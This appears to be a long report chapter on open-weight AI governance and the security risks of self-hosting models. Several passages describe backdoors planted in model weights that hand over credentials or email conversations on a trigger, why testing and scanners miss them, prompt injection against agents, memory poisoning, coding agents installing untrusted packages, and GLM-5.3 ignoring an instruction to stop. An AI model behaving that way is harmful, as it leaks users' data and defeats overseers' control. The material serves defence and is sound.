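Developers can delay the spread of a capable open-weight model, and governments can restrict who may lawfully use one, but neither can retrieve copies that have already been downloaded. Z.ai, for example, delayed the release of the GLM-5.3 weights by two weeks in August 2026. That summer, officials in Washington argued over whether to ban Chinese models. A ban would do little to stop criminals, but it could force a law-abiding company to give up a model it relies on.

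### What a developer can do before release

Because release is permanent, a developer has to take precautions beforehand. Probably the most informative is to retrain a copy of its own model for harmful tasks, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), from Z.ai and the AI safety social enterprise Concordia AI, call this step necessary in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They argue that ordinary tests, in which evaluators send requests and read the answers, show only the least that a model could do for a hostile user.

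They also want developers to set a lower danger threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones. The developer of a closed model might accept a certain level of hacking skill because its filters and account bans would catch some of the misuse, but the same skill is more dangerous in a published model. Under their scheme, a developer publishes a "green" model in full, releases a "yellow" one in stages or to selected users, and suspends the release of a "red" one.

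The weakness is in deciding which colour applies. Tse and colleagues take their red lines from an earlier framework for AI in general. They leave the extra margin for open weights to an overall judgement about who might misuse the model, what it could help them do, where people would run it and how well society could cope. The developer makes that judgement about its own product, and outsiders would find it hard to disprove it.

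Their advice to repeat tests after any important change in training is easier to check. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and changed only the later training, but the score on ExploitBench more than doubled. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws, and its skill at exploiting them grew more than the company intended. A developer that relied on GLM-5.2's safety results would have missed the increase.

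In principle, a developer could also publish a model without its most dangerous abilities. Some researchers train models with particular abilities in separate modules, which the developer can remove before release. Tse and colleagues report that this has worked only at small scale. Thinking Machines, a company that sells fine-tuning, says in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that it is researching whether dangerous capabilities can be separated from general intelligence. Hacking ability would be hard to remove this way, as it is hard to prevent by filtering training data.

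Finally, a developer can widen access gradually. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, releasing larger and larger versions over nine months so it could notice problems along the way. It called this a "staged release", a term people now use for almost any gradual opening of access. The options differ in how much control the developer keeps.

| Form of release | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do |
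|---|---|---|
| Online service for vetted partners | People whose identity and purpose the developer has checked | Monitor use, ban users and withdraw the model |
| Online service for the public | Anyone with an account | The same, with less knowledge of who the users are |
| Download for approved users | Researchers or auditors who receive the weights | Choose the recipients, but not see what they do or undo a leak |
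| Published weights | Anyone | Offer a new version |

In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues, of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposed tying a model's place on this scale to demonstrated safety, so that a developer would open a model only when it had credible evidence that it could mitigate the risks. They identified the lack of a common standard as the main obstacle, since one company can freely publish a model of a kind that another considers too dangerous. If five developers are about to reach the same level of capability and four hold back, that level still becomes available to everybody when the fifth publishes its model.

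### The GLM-5.3 delay

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks because the model's hacking ability had grown faster than expected. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that the model itself was available from launch through Z.ai's coding products and programming interface, with subscriptions starting at $18 a month. During those two weeks, Z.ai had as much control over the full model as a closed developer has.

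Tse and colleagues, three of whom work for Z.ai, present the release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice. They say vetted security partners evaluated the model first, wider access followed, and the weights came last. Partners may well have had the model before 14 August, but from that day anyone could pay to use most of it.

Z.ai also published the weights of a smaller relative, GLM-5.3-Flash, while it was still holding back the full model. Flash has 320 billion weights to the full model's 753 billion, and its MIT licence allows almost any use. It may be much weaker at hacking, but it let anyone practise removing the refusals from a model of this family without waiting for the full one. Anthropic's cheap alteration, described earlier, was of Flash.

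The full weights appeared on 28 August. ilSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI*, relying on the company's account, reports that the preceding fortnight was spent on safety evaluation and "hardening". Z.ai's model card, the document published with the weights on Hugging Face, gives scores on three hacking tests but no results from the safety evaluation, so outsiders cannot tell what the hardening changed. In Irregular's and Anthropic's tests, the released model still rarely refused requests unless they were openly harmful, though it may have refused even less often before the hardening.

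By 6 September, nine days after the release, Hugging Face had counted 410,074 downloads in the past month. That number includes repeated and automated downloads, so the number of users is lower. Other developers had posted 37 compressed versions, which need less memory but lose some accuracy. The German site KIberblick put the minimum memory at 217 gigabytes, which is more than an ordinary laptop has but available on a rented server.

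Z.ai's licence lets users run and fine-tune GLM-5.3 and sell products that use it, but an organisation with more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass a security review before offering the model to others as a service, according to the company's Li Zixuan, quoted by the Chinese technology site IT Home. In practice this condition applies to the largest cloud companies. Hosting companies are a sensible place for a check, since they can identify customers and watch for abuse, as Tse and colleagues point out. But the condition exempts smaller hosts and everyone who runs a private copy.

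Licences are weak protection against people who intend to break them. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's open-weight models although the licence prohibited it. Tse and colleagues write that restrictions often disappear when somebody uploads a modified version.

Two weeks was probably also too short for independent testing. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the weights came out. It published its estimate for GLM-5.3 on 17 September, 20 days after the weights came out and 34 days after the model's launch. CAISI might work faster with early access and a deadline, but at its 2026 pace, a developer that wanted an independent assessment before releasing weights would have to wait at least three weeks, and longer if it wanted time to act on the result.

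Z.ai's delay was still worthwhile. It gave defenders a date to work towards and cost the company little, because Z.ai was selling access in the meantime. Z.ai is a Chinese company and had no known obligation to wait, so the delay is some evidence against the common assumption that Chinese developers will publish any model immediately. But according to Axios, Z.ai admitted it would have no control over how people used or changed the model after release.

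### The open letter and Amodei's reply

In late July 2026, reports that the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese models set off a public argument among American AI companies. The main statement in favour of open weights is Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, promoted it in his first post on X.

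The signatories compare open weights to open-source software, which now runs most of the internet. They argue that published models let start-ups and universities build on advanced AI without paying frontier prices, that competition between many developers lowers costs, and that a single provider cannot lock in customers who hold the weights. They accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace. They respond that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that closed models can also be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't see. They ask the government to fund computing for researchers and avoid "premature restrictions". They also defend distillation as a normal technique and want narrower legal remedies for its unlawful use.

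The open-weights letter had 25 signatories at launch, none of which sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. OpenAI and Google, which mostly sell closed models, joined over the first weekend. The marketing news site PPC Land counted 77 signatories by 28 July, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 on 2 August. The list that Microsoft posted later that month has about 270 names.

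Many of the signatories would gain from what they ask for. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia benefits from every additional model that creates demand for its chips. Cloud companies can rent out machines to run open-weight models, and software companies save money by using the models. OpenAI's reasons are less clear, and Fortune (2026) asked whether the big AI companies' support was genuine. Greg Brockman warned about open-weight models with strong hacking skills about three weeks after OpenAI signed. OpenAI gave up little by signing, since the letter doesn't commit anyone to publishing or testing a model.

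Anthropic was the only frontier developer not to sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a reply published by Anthropic on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. His main worry is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression. He argues that this danger is the same whether or not the government publishes the weights, and that the worst case may be a model it trains in secret.

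His second worry is misuse in cyberattacks and biological attacks, where he thinks open weights may well be riskier than closed models because developers can't monitor or withdraw them. But he thinks stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses." He proposes stricter controls on selling advanced chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, wherever it comes from. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

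Amodei has commercial interests too. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes Anthropic as defending a business model that OpenAI and Google also depend on, while it prepares for a share sale that could value it at a trillion dollars. Controls on chips and distillation would slow the Chinese developers whose cheap models are taking Anthropic's customers. Mandatory testing would also tend to favour closed models, because a closed developer can pass by adding filters and monitoring, while an open-weight developer can rely only on safeguards built into the weights. Favouring closed models may be right if open weights are riskier, but it would benefit Anthropic either way.

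Both sides oppose a general ban but disagree about who should have to produce evidence, and when. The signatories want protections that respond to "real and demonstrated harms". Amodei wants a developer to find out before release whether its model is dangerous, and he doubts the letter's claim that wide access favours defenders. In biology, for example, he fears that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccines and treatments take years.

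The evidence on hacking supports both sides. Hugging Face could not have investigated its break-in the way it did without a downloadable model, but attackers used GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek against 19 organisations before defenders had finished patching. For harms that might be both severe and irreversible, testing models before release, as Amodei proposes, seems safer, because by the time a harm has been demonstrated the weights are already out. The serious practical problem, which he acknowledges, is that the tests would have to be global, so the Chinese government would have to take part. A mandatory American test would bind OpenAI and Meta but leave Z.ai free to publish from Beijing.

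### Law and official policy

American policy has mostly favoured open weights. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set safety standards and reporting duties for developers of advanced AI, and led to a 2024 report on open weights from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department. According to Tech Trends, a technology blog, the NTIA concluded that restricting wide access to weights was unnecessary at the time and might harm American interests. The agency recommended that the government collect evidence about the risks and be ready to act if they grew.

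President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Özcan and colleagues found that by July 2025 the United States had no enforceable framework governing the development or release of open-weight models, and that a senior White House adviser had spoken in favour of American leadership in them. The NTIA reached its conclusion when no open-weight model was known to have helped an attacker, so its evidence is out of date, though the conclusion may still be right.

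The dispute of July 2026 was about Chinese models in particular, and the administration was divided. David Sacks, the White House adviser, championed open weights, while other officials accused Chinese companies of copying American models. By mid-August, according to Axios, the administration seemed to be discussing ways to regulate open-weight models more generally, but nothing had become law. A company making plans in December 2026 should have a lawyer confirm the current position, because the situation was changing from week to week that summer.

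The European Union's AI Act doesn't prohibit publishing weights. It excuses developers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if a model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models. Developers of those models must evaluate and attack them to find weaknesses, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, whether or not they publish the weights. The Code of Practice of July 2025 is a voluntary guide to meeting these binding duties. Özcan and colleagues note that because nobody can monitor published weights closely, the Code encourages open-weight developers to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, documentation, and warnings to the companies that build on their models.

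The European rules can also apply to a company that adapts a model. Tse and colleagues explain that whoever modifies a general-purpose model legally becomes its provider if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A bank that fine-tunes GLM on its own code probably wouldn't become a provider, but a security company that trains a model to be much better at hacking might.

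Only the Chinese government can directly stop Z.ai, Moonshot, Alibaba or DeepSeek from publishing models. China's 2023 rules on generative AI services cover open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues found that they dealt mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights. A Chinese national standards committee has since called for model developers and open-source communities to agree on prohibited uses and to tell users about the risks. These measures would help careful users, but like the European duties, they don't control what someone does with a model file they already have.

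### Planning for a ban

A security planner can't count on any of these measures to keep a capable model away from attackers. A delay such as Z.ai's postpones their access by weeks. A ban in one country doesn't stop developers elsewhere from publishing models, and companies in China, France and the United States all do so. A ban also doesn't delete the copies on private machines. If the United States banned GLM-5.3, American companies could no longer use it lawfully, but they would face about the same threat from attackers.

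The company could even be worse off if it had been using the model to check its own code or investigate intrusions. Coinbase would have to replace both GLM and Kimi, probably with models that cost more. Government customers may impose limits before any general law does. Australia barred DeepSeek's products from government devices in February 2025, and a supplier to a government with such a ban might have to bar them too.

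Closed models don't remove this risk. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 affected customers who had done nothing wrong and had no Chinese software. A banned downloaded model, by contrast, would keep running until the company switched it off. That might allow an orderly change if the rule included a transition period, but the company would also be responsible for finding every copy, including any that staff had installed without telling the security team.

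The practical precaution is for a company to keep a second model, from a developer in another country, that it has already tested on its own work. Revolut's model changes in early 2026 show that a company with skilled engineers can switch within months. A company that has tied its tools to a single model, or doesn't know which of its suppliers use that model, would probably take longer.

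## What risks does an organisation take on when it runs or builds its own AI?

An organisation that hosts a model or builds its own AI tools has to check the model file, test the model, secure the server and limit what the finished application can do. The developer of a closed model does much, but not all, of this for its customers. Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, told Cybernews that both open and closed models have vulnerabilities and that a business has to secure the whole system it deploys.

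In 2026, attackers hid malware in what looked like AI models and took over thousands of poorly maintained AI servers. Backdoors inside a model's weights are much harder to find, but researchers rather than criminals built the best-documented ones.

| Step | What can go wrong | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading the file | The file is a fake or carries malware | Attacks on users of Hugging Face |
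| Choosing and adapting the model | The weights contain a backdoor, or changes weaken the model's refusals | Researchers' demonstrations |
| Hosting the model | Strangers reach the server or exploit unpatched software | Attacks on thousands of servers |
| Connecting it to data and tools | An agent follows an outsider's instructions or installs unsafe software | Researchers' tests, including one that reached companies' live systems |

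### Malicious files

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. An account named Open-OSS then copied its description almost word for word onto another Hugging Face page and added a program that installed malware on Windows computers. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the fake reached the top of the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, before Hugging Face disabled it. The attackers probably inflated that number to make the page look trustworthy, so nobody knows how many people they infected. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, found six more pages with a similar program, including one named after DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

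The malware took screenshots and stole browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. It was in a separate program that the page told victims to run to start the model, not in the weights. A company that let staff download only from developers' verified accounts would have avoided this attack.

The file that holds a model's weights can also be dangerous, because developers have often distributed models in Pickle, a format that can run code as soon as somebody loads the file. Researchers at F5 Labs, part of the security company F5, say that attackers have hidden programs in such files, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. They advise companies not to treat a model-sharing site's own scans as a guarantee of safety.

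A file can also become dangerous after a company has approved it. A security researcher named Düzgün scanned more than 3 million Hugging Face repositories, the project pages that hold model files, and found malware in five models advertised as "uncensored". According to the Japanese site GIGAZINE's report, *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, one account published two of them on 14 and 16 November 2026 with the malware already inside but nothing to start it. An update on 26 November made AI applications run the malware when they loaded the model. The malware then sent out passwords saved in the user's browser and mined cryptocurrency while the computer was idle.

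Five models are a tiny share of 3 million repositories, though a scanner can miss malware it doesn't recognise. A company that had tested one of these models on 20 November, found nothing wrong and accepted updates automatically would have been running the malware six days later. It would have been safer to keep the tested copy and check every update as if it were a new download.

### Backdoors in the weights

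A backdoor can be hidden in a model's weights, with no ordinary malware in the file. It affects the model's behaviour only when the input contains a trigger, such as a rare phrase, a customer's name or a date. *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the security company ProjectDiscovery as saying that people who download altered weights without checking them mostly want a model that doesn't refuse requests.

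ProjectDiscovery planted a backdoor in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using a public dataset and a rented GPU. Help Net Security reports that when the model ran inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, it handed over the project's credentials once the trigger appeared. Companies can easily end up running a backdoored model in a coding agent. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics* (2026), an article for Codex users, points out that Codex CLI connects readily to locally hosted models, and that a fine-tuned model may come from Hugging Face, a company's own registry or a colleague.

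Poisoning an open-weight model costs little. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer who also works for Semgrep, needed ten training examples, about an hour and less than $100 to make one write exploitable code. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones. Mada, in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, describes a similar experiment on five open-weight models and found poisoning simple and reliable whatever the model's design.

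The most carefully measured demonstration comes from the security company Pillar Security and Fujitsu's European research arm. In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered 0.019% of the weights of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Alibaba released in August 2026. They then gave it 115 harmful requests from one public collection and 50 from another, with and without the trigger, using a separately altered copy of the model for each collection.

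With the trigger, the copies gave harmful answers to 47.8% of the requests in the larger collection and 64.0% in the smaller one. Without it, the rates were 0.9% (one answer) and zero, compared with 1.7% (two answers) and zero for the original model. A company that tested refusals without knowing the trigger would have had no reason to suspect the altered copy. One of the altered copies answered 84 of 100 ordinary factual questions correctly, and the original answered 87. Fogel and colleagues set out to show that this kind of backdoor is possible, and did not measure how common it is.

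Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that Microsoft's researchers made an even smaller change, altering fewer than ten of a model's neurons (the small units that do its calculations) without retraining it. In one example, a change of date during a routine task set off the backdoor, and the agent downloaded and ran an attacker's code. Microsoft had not seen attackers use the technique. It warns that models a company trains itself are also exposed, because an attacker with a stolen account or access to the company's storage could change their weights.

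### Why testing cannot rule out a backdoor

Testing shows only how a model responds to the inputs tried. Fogel and colleagues' main trigger was a made-up code of three letters and four digits. There are about 176 million such codes, so even a company that guessed the format and tried a million of them would cover less than 1%.

A backdoor can be triggered by the length of the input rather than a particular piece of text, so an ordinary conversation can set it off by going on long enough. Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo tested this in an experiment. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) reports that once a conversation passed 700 tokens, the model tried to email the conversation's contents out in 75% of trials. The researchers call this a proof of concept and say that its reliability depends on the model and the software around it.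 The three representative defences they tried either failed or caught the attack by accident.

Companies may also test a model too early to find a backdoor. Another team altered image-recognition models so that the backdoor worked only after somebody had adapted the model to a new task. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) reports that in one test before adaptation, the trigger worked 0.10% of the time, the same rate as on a clean model. After adaptation it worked close to 99% of the time. The team tried six published defences on the altered models. Two rated all six models clean, and a third removed the backdoor but damaged the model too badly to be useful. These results come from image models and may not carry over to language models, but a company that scans only the file it downloads could miss this kind of backdoor.

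Retraining a suspect model on clean data doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. The backdoor triggered by length still worked about 40% of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task. Many companies fine-tune a downloaded model on their own data, and some may assume that this removes any backdoor.

A company that has a model's weights can try more kinds of test, but it may still miss a hidden ability. *Hiding Capabilities in AI Models* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper in which researchers hid an encrypted ability inside a model's weights. They argue that, under common assumptions about encryption, finding such an ability is provably hard even for someone who can inspect every weight. Four kinds of test failed to bring out the hidden ability. It was a small chemistry task, so the experiment shows a limit on testing in principle, not a danger in the models that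 companies now use.

Scanning for backdoors is still worthwhile because not every attacker will be so careful. In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner that looks for signs of a backdoor without knowing the trigger, then lists text that might be the trigger. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), Microsoft reports few false alarms but says the scanner cannot detect every kind of backdoor. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output. It might well miss a backdoor triggered by length, since no piece of text sets that off. A company should stop using a model if the scanner finds a working trigger, but a clean result should change its plans much less.

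### The Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance

In October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance on managing the risks of open-weight models. It sorts 30 specific types of risk into five categories: cybersecurity, data protection, content, interaction between people and AI, and bias. This breadth is useful because a security team would usually think of the first two categories and might leave the others unassigned.

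The most important advice here is to "establish provenance before behavior". Provenance is evidence of where a file came from and that nobody has altered it since. Microsoft and NVIDIA want companies to settle this before they test a model because, as Help Net Security quotes from their guidance, "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." If a model has no signature, they advise the company to record its integrity as an open risk, which is more honest than treating a clean test result as a substitute for provenance.

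Microsoft and NVIDIA gain when businesses host their own models, but their advice makes hosting more work, and it agrees with what independent researchers have found about backdoors. They plan to cover the systems and applications built around a model in later papers, so businesses already connecting agents to their data need advice from elsewhere for now.

### What a signature proves

A developer signs a model by computing a short fingerprint of the file and signing that fingerprint with a secret key. Anyone with the developer's public key can check the signature and whether the fingerprint matches the file they received. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. Fogel and colleagues built a check of this kind and tested it on the full Qwen model, where it accepted the original and rejected the altered copy. The check has to cover every part of the model, because their attack left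 most parts untouched.

A valid signature proves that a file is the one the key holder published, but not that the key holder is who the company thinks it is. Open-OSS could have signed its fake Privacy Filter with its own key, and a careless user would have seen a valid signature. Fogel and colleagues acknowledge that a signature also can't reveal that a model was malicious when the developer signed it. F5's researchers point out that the developers of Chinese open-weight models give no guarantee about how the models were trained, and that models from Meta, Google and Mistral have security limitations too.

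| Where somebody planted the backdoor | Does the developer's signature reveal it? | What else might help |
|---|---|---|
| In the developer's own training, before release | No | Scans, and limits on what the model can do |
| In a copy that somebody altered and re-uploaded | Yes | Comparing the weights with the original |
| In the organisation's fine-tuning data | No, because fine-tuning changes the file anyway | Checking where the training examples came from |
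| In the organisation's stored copy | Yes, if the organisation hasn't adapted the model | The organisation's own signature on each adapted version |

Fine-tuning data can introduce a backdoor, a risk that usually gets too little attention. In the experiment with the length trigger, the researchers needed as few as 90 poisoned examples, which would be easy to overlook in a large dataset from a contractor. The company would add the backdoor itself by fine-tuning on that data, even if it had downloaded the model from the right source with a valid signature.

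Microsoft advises companies to check adapted models for tampering by comparing every saved version with its declared original before deployment and after each update. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights across the whole model, while Microsoft's own edits showed up as large changes in a few places. AI agents could spot such anomalies when researchers asked them to look, but Help Net Security quotes Microsoft's Dimitris Papailiopoulos as saying that reliable detection requires the original weights. A backdoor introduced through fine-tuning data would probably be harder to find this way because its effects would be mixed with the legitimate changes.

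### Adapting and compressing a model

Companies usually fine-tune a downloaded model, merge it with another, or compress it before using it. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that any of these changes can weaken the model's built-in protections without affecting its performance on ordinary tasks. The people who adapt the model may not notice, because they usually judge it by how well it does those tasks.

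CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 shows what a check on compression usually covers. CAISI tested a compressed version because Z.ai itself seems to serve that version to customers. To confirm that compression had not damaged the model, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on a science test and a mathematics test. That was reasonable for a study of the model's ability, but a bank that did the same would not learn whether its compressed GLM still refused harmful requests. CAISI also ran its safety tests on the compressed version, and it warns that the same model on another company's service might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

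Compressed copies also make provenance harder to verify. Other developers have posted dozens of compressed versions of GLM-5.3, and these files can't match Z.ai's signature or fingerprint. An organisation that needs a smaller model could download the original and compress it itself, which takes more work but leaves a record of every change.

Whatever the organisation does to the model, Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend controls outside the weights that a security team can update quickly, such as input filters, output checks, access restrictions and limits on the number of requests. Retraining a model each time someone discovers a new attack would take too long.

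### Exposed servers

Attackers have found it easier to exploit the software around a running model than its weights. Black Lotus Labs, the research team at the network company Lumen, discovered a campaign that had infected more than 3,400 servers since April 2026, mostly in the United States and Western Europe. According to Help Net Security's *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (2026), most of the victims appeared to be running vulnerable versions of open-source AI software, such as LiteLLM, which passes requests from a company's applications to different models, and Ollama, which runs open-weight models on the user's own machine. The attackers used the servers to mine cryptocurrency and find more victims.

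The owners could probably have prevented many of these infections. By April, LiteLLM's developers had fixed the flaw that the attackers probably used, before the attackers began scanning widely in May. According to Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say*, Ollama doesn't accept connections from the internet by default, so the owners of exposed Ollama servers, or somebody working for them, had probably changed the settings.

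Login details stored on the server can be worth more to an attacker than its computing power. In July 2026 XLab, a research team at the Chinese security company QiAnXin, reported on NadMesh, a botnet whose operator searches for exposed AI services and collects the cloud credentials on them. The operator's control panel showed a count of 3,811 different keys to Amazon's cloud service, but The Hacker News' *New NadMesh Botnet Hunts Exposed AI Services for Cloud Keys* (2026) points out that the panel's numbers contradict each other. For example, it showed 17,700 installations in total but 95,700 in the past 24 hours. XLab's own sensors give firmer evidence of growth, having recorded almost no addresses spreading the malware in late June and about 139 a day in the first week of July.

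AI services attracted the operator, but most of the attack attempts XLab recorded had little to do with AI. More than half went through Docker and Jenkins, which developers use to package and test software. Under 1% tried to run commands through MCP, the protocol that connects models to outside tools. A security team that keeps its other servers patched and off the public internet already knows most of how to protect a model server.

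The number of MCP services on the internet is growing. Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted 12,520 reachable services on 28 April 2026 and more than 21,000 on 6 May. Roughly 90 of them offered a tool that runs commands on the server. MCP leaves login checks optional, and many organisations skip them. Some reachable services may still require a password, so these counts don't show how many an attacker could use. Part of such a fast rise might also come from better scanning.

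In a smaller study, Cybernews researchers found 98 installations of Open WebUI, a popular chat interface for locally hosted models, that required no login. According to TechRadar's *Multiple OpenWebUI AI servers infected with cryptominers and infostealers*, attackers had already compromised 45 of them, and only 11 were working normally. More than 2,000 other installations let anyone create an account.

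For most organisations, finding exposed servers and closing them off is a better first use of time than searching model weights for backdoors. Attackers are already exploiting these servers, and the fix is often an update or a changed setting. Finding the servers may take longer, because teams tend to install this kind of software for a quick experiment and then forget about it.

### Agents that follow planted instructions

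A language model receives the user's request and the material it is working on as one stream of text, so it can treat a sentence in an email as a request from its user. Attackers exploit this by hiding instructions in emails, web pages or code that an agent will read, a technique called agent hijacking or prompt injection. The damage depends on what the agent is allowed to do. An agent that can only summarise emails might produce a misleading summary, while one that can also send them might forward confidential messages to a stranger.

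In 2025 CAISI found that agents running on DeepSeek's models followed malicious instructions about 12 times as often as agents running on leading American models. CAISI's later test of GLM-5.2 doesn't support extending that finding to Chinese or open-weight models in general. GLM-5.2 is also a Chinese open-weight model, and it resisted every public attack that CAISI tried.

CAISI ran that test in a simulated office. Each agent worked with made-up emails, calendar entries and documents, and the hidden instructions were meant to make it carry out one of four malicious tasks. For every combination of task and document type, CAISI found the attack that worked best against each model and used it in the final test. This made the test fairly demanding, as a real attack would be.

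GLM-5.2 did worse than the closed American models when an automated system kept refining the attacks. That part of the test covered only one malicious task, delivered in one way, with five runs, so the ranking is less certain than the result for public attacks. It may still matter more to a company that self-hosts GLM, because attackers can practise on the same weights.

The two results show that resistance to hijacking varies a great deal between models of similar origin. They don't show how much open-weight models have improved, because DeepSeek and Z.ai train their models differently. A company choosing a model should look for a hijacking test of that model, and repeat the test after fine-tuning or compressing it.

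Paying for a closed model doesn't remove the risk. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, reported an attack that let an outsider run code on the machine of someone using Claude Code or Codex to check a software library for security flaws. The institute's *Exploit Brief* says the attack worked with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, among other models, through text scattered across the library's source code. It needed no unusual settings beyond the modes in which the agents approve many of their own actions. The attack targets companies that use AI to look for flaws in code from strangers, as many defenders now do.

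Attackers can also target the memory of agents that remember earlier conversations. *Hidden in Memory*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, studies documents and web pages that cause an assistant to store a false memory about its user. Deleting the harmful document doesn't remove the false memory, which can affect several later conversations, so the organisation would also have to inspect or clear the agent's memory.

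No model resists every attack and no test rules out every backdoor, so the most dependable protection is to limit what an agent can do when it goes wrong. Microsoft recommends giving each agent only the permissions it needs, running the code it writes in an isolated environment, restricting its internet access, and requiring a person to approve actions with serious consequences. These measures work the same way whether the agent goes wrong because of a backdoor, a planted instruction or an ordinary mistake. A rule in the agent's instructions is much weaker, as Irregular found when GLM-5.3 kept using remembered code after being told to stop.

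Human approval is the hardest of these to keep up. If 2,000 engineers each had an agent that asked for permission 20 times a day, they would answer 40,000 requests a day, and many would start approving them without reading them. Approval probably works best for a short list of actions, such as sending money, deleting data or changing access rights.

### Tools that staff build and use

Staff who build or set up their own agents usually give them whatever access makes them work. A finance analyst might build an agent that reads suppliers' invoices from a mailbox and enters the payments. Anyone who can email an invoice to that mailbox can then put text in front of a program that moves money. The analyst could greatly reduce the danger by letting the agent prepare payments and having a colleague release them, but this safeguard depends on the analyst thinking of it.

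Coding agents used by staff have already installed untrusted code at some of the largest companies in the United States. Programmers build software partly from packages, ready-made code that they download from public sites, and anyone can register an unclaimed package name. Schneier, in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, describes researchers who registered a handful of unclaimed names that appeared in files agents read. Their packages did nothing except contact the researchers' server when a machine ran them.

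Within an hour, the server received a message from inside a Fortune 500 company. A few dozen more followed, some from other Fortune 500 companies and others from start-ups. The packages also recorded which program had started each installation, and these programs included coding agents such as Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Hermes, from the open-model developer Nous Research.

Nobody knows how many agents came across the names and left them alone, so the experiment can't show how often agents make this mistake. But it does show that the mistake happens on real company networks and that the companies' controls didn't stop it. A criminal who had registered the same names could have run any code with the permissions of the employee whose agent installed it. Schneier expects attackers to exploit this and compares the possible result to the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders reached thousands of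 organisations in 2020 through an update to widely used software.

A company could block this route by making agents install packages only from an approved internal list. The company would have to enforce this on the network or the employee's machine, because an agent might not follow an instruction, and the restriction would cover only the agents that the security team knows about. The tools that NadMesh's operator searches for include n8n and Langflow, which staff use to build AI workflows without much programming. If an employee sets one up on a rented server and stores the company's cloud keys there, none of the controls on the company's own network protect it.

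## What risks arrive through AI in other companies' products?

When a company buys software with AI in it, the supplier maintains the model and the servers. In return, the company usually gives the supplier lasting access to some of its data and accepts that the supplier may change the model. Both the access and the changes can cause problems for many customers at once. In August 2025 thieves used access tokens stolen from one supplier to export data from hundreds of customers' accounts. A year later OpenAI said it would stop providing its models to Cursor, a popular coding tool, and three months passed before developers learned that they could keep using them there.

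### How an AI integration works

A sales department might add an AI assistant to Salesforce, the online service where it keeps its customer records. Once an administrator approves the connection, Salesforce issues the assistant's supplier a token, a string of characters that gives access to those records. This method, called OAuth, lets customers connect other companies' products without giving those companies their passwords. An access token usually expires fairly soon, but the supplier can also hold a refresh token, which obtains new access tokens without anyone logging in again. Security teams call this a standing credential, and it can let the supplier keep reading the records long after the sales department has forgotten about the connection.

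Anyone who steals the tokens can generally do the same. Salesforce checks that a token is valid, but it doesn't ask for a password or a phone code, because the customer approved access at the start.

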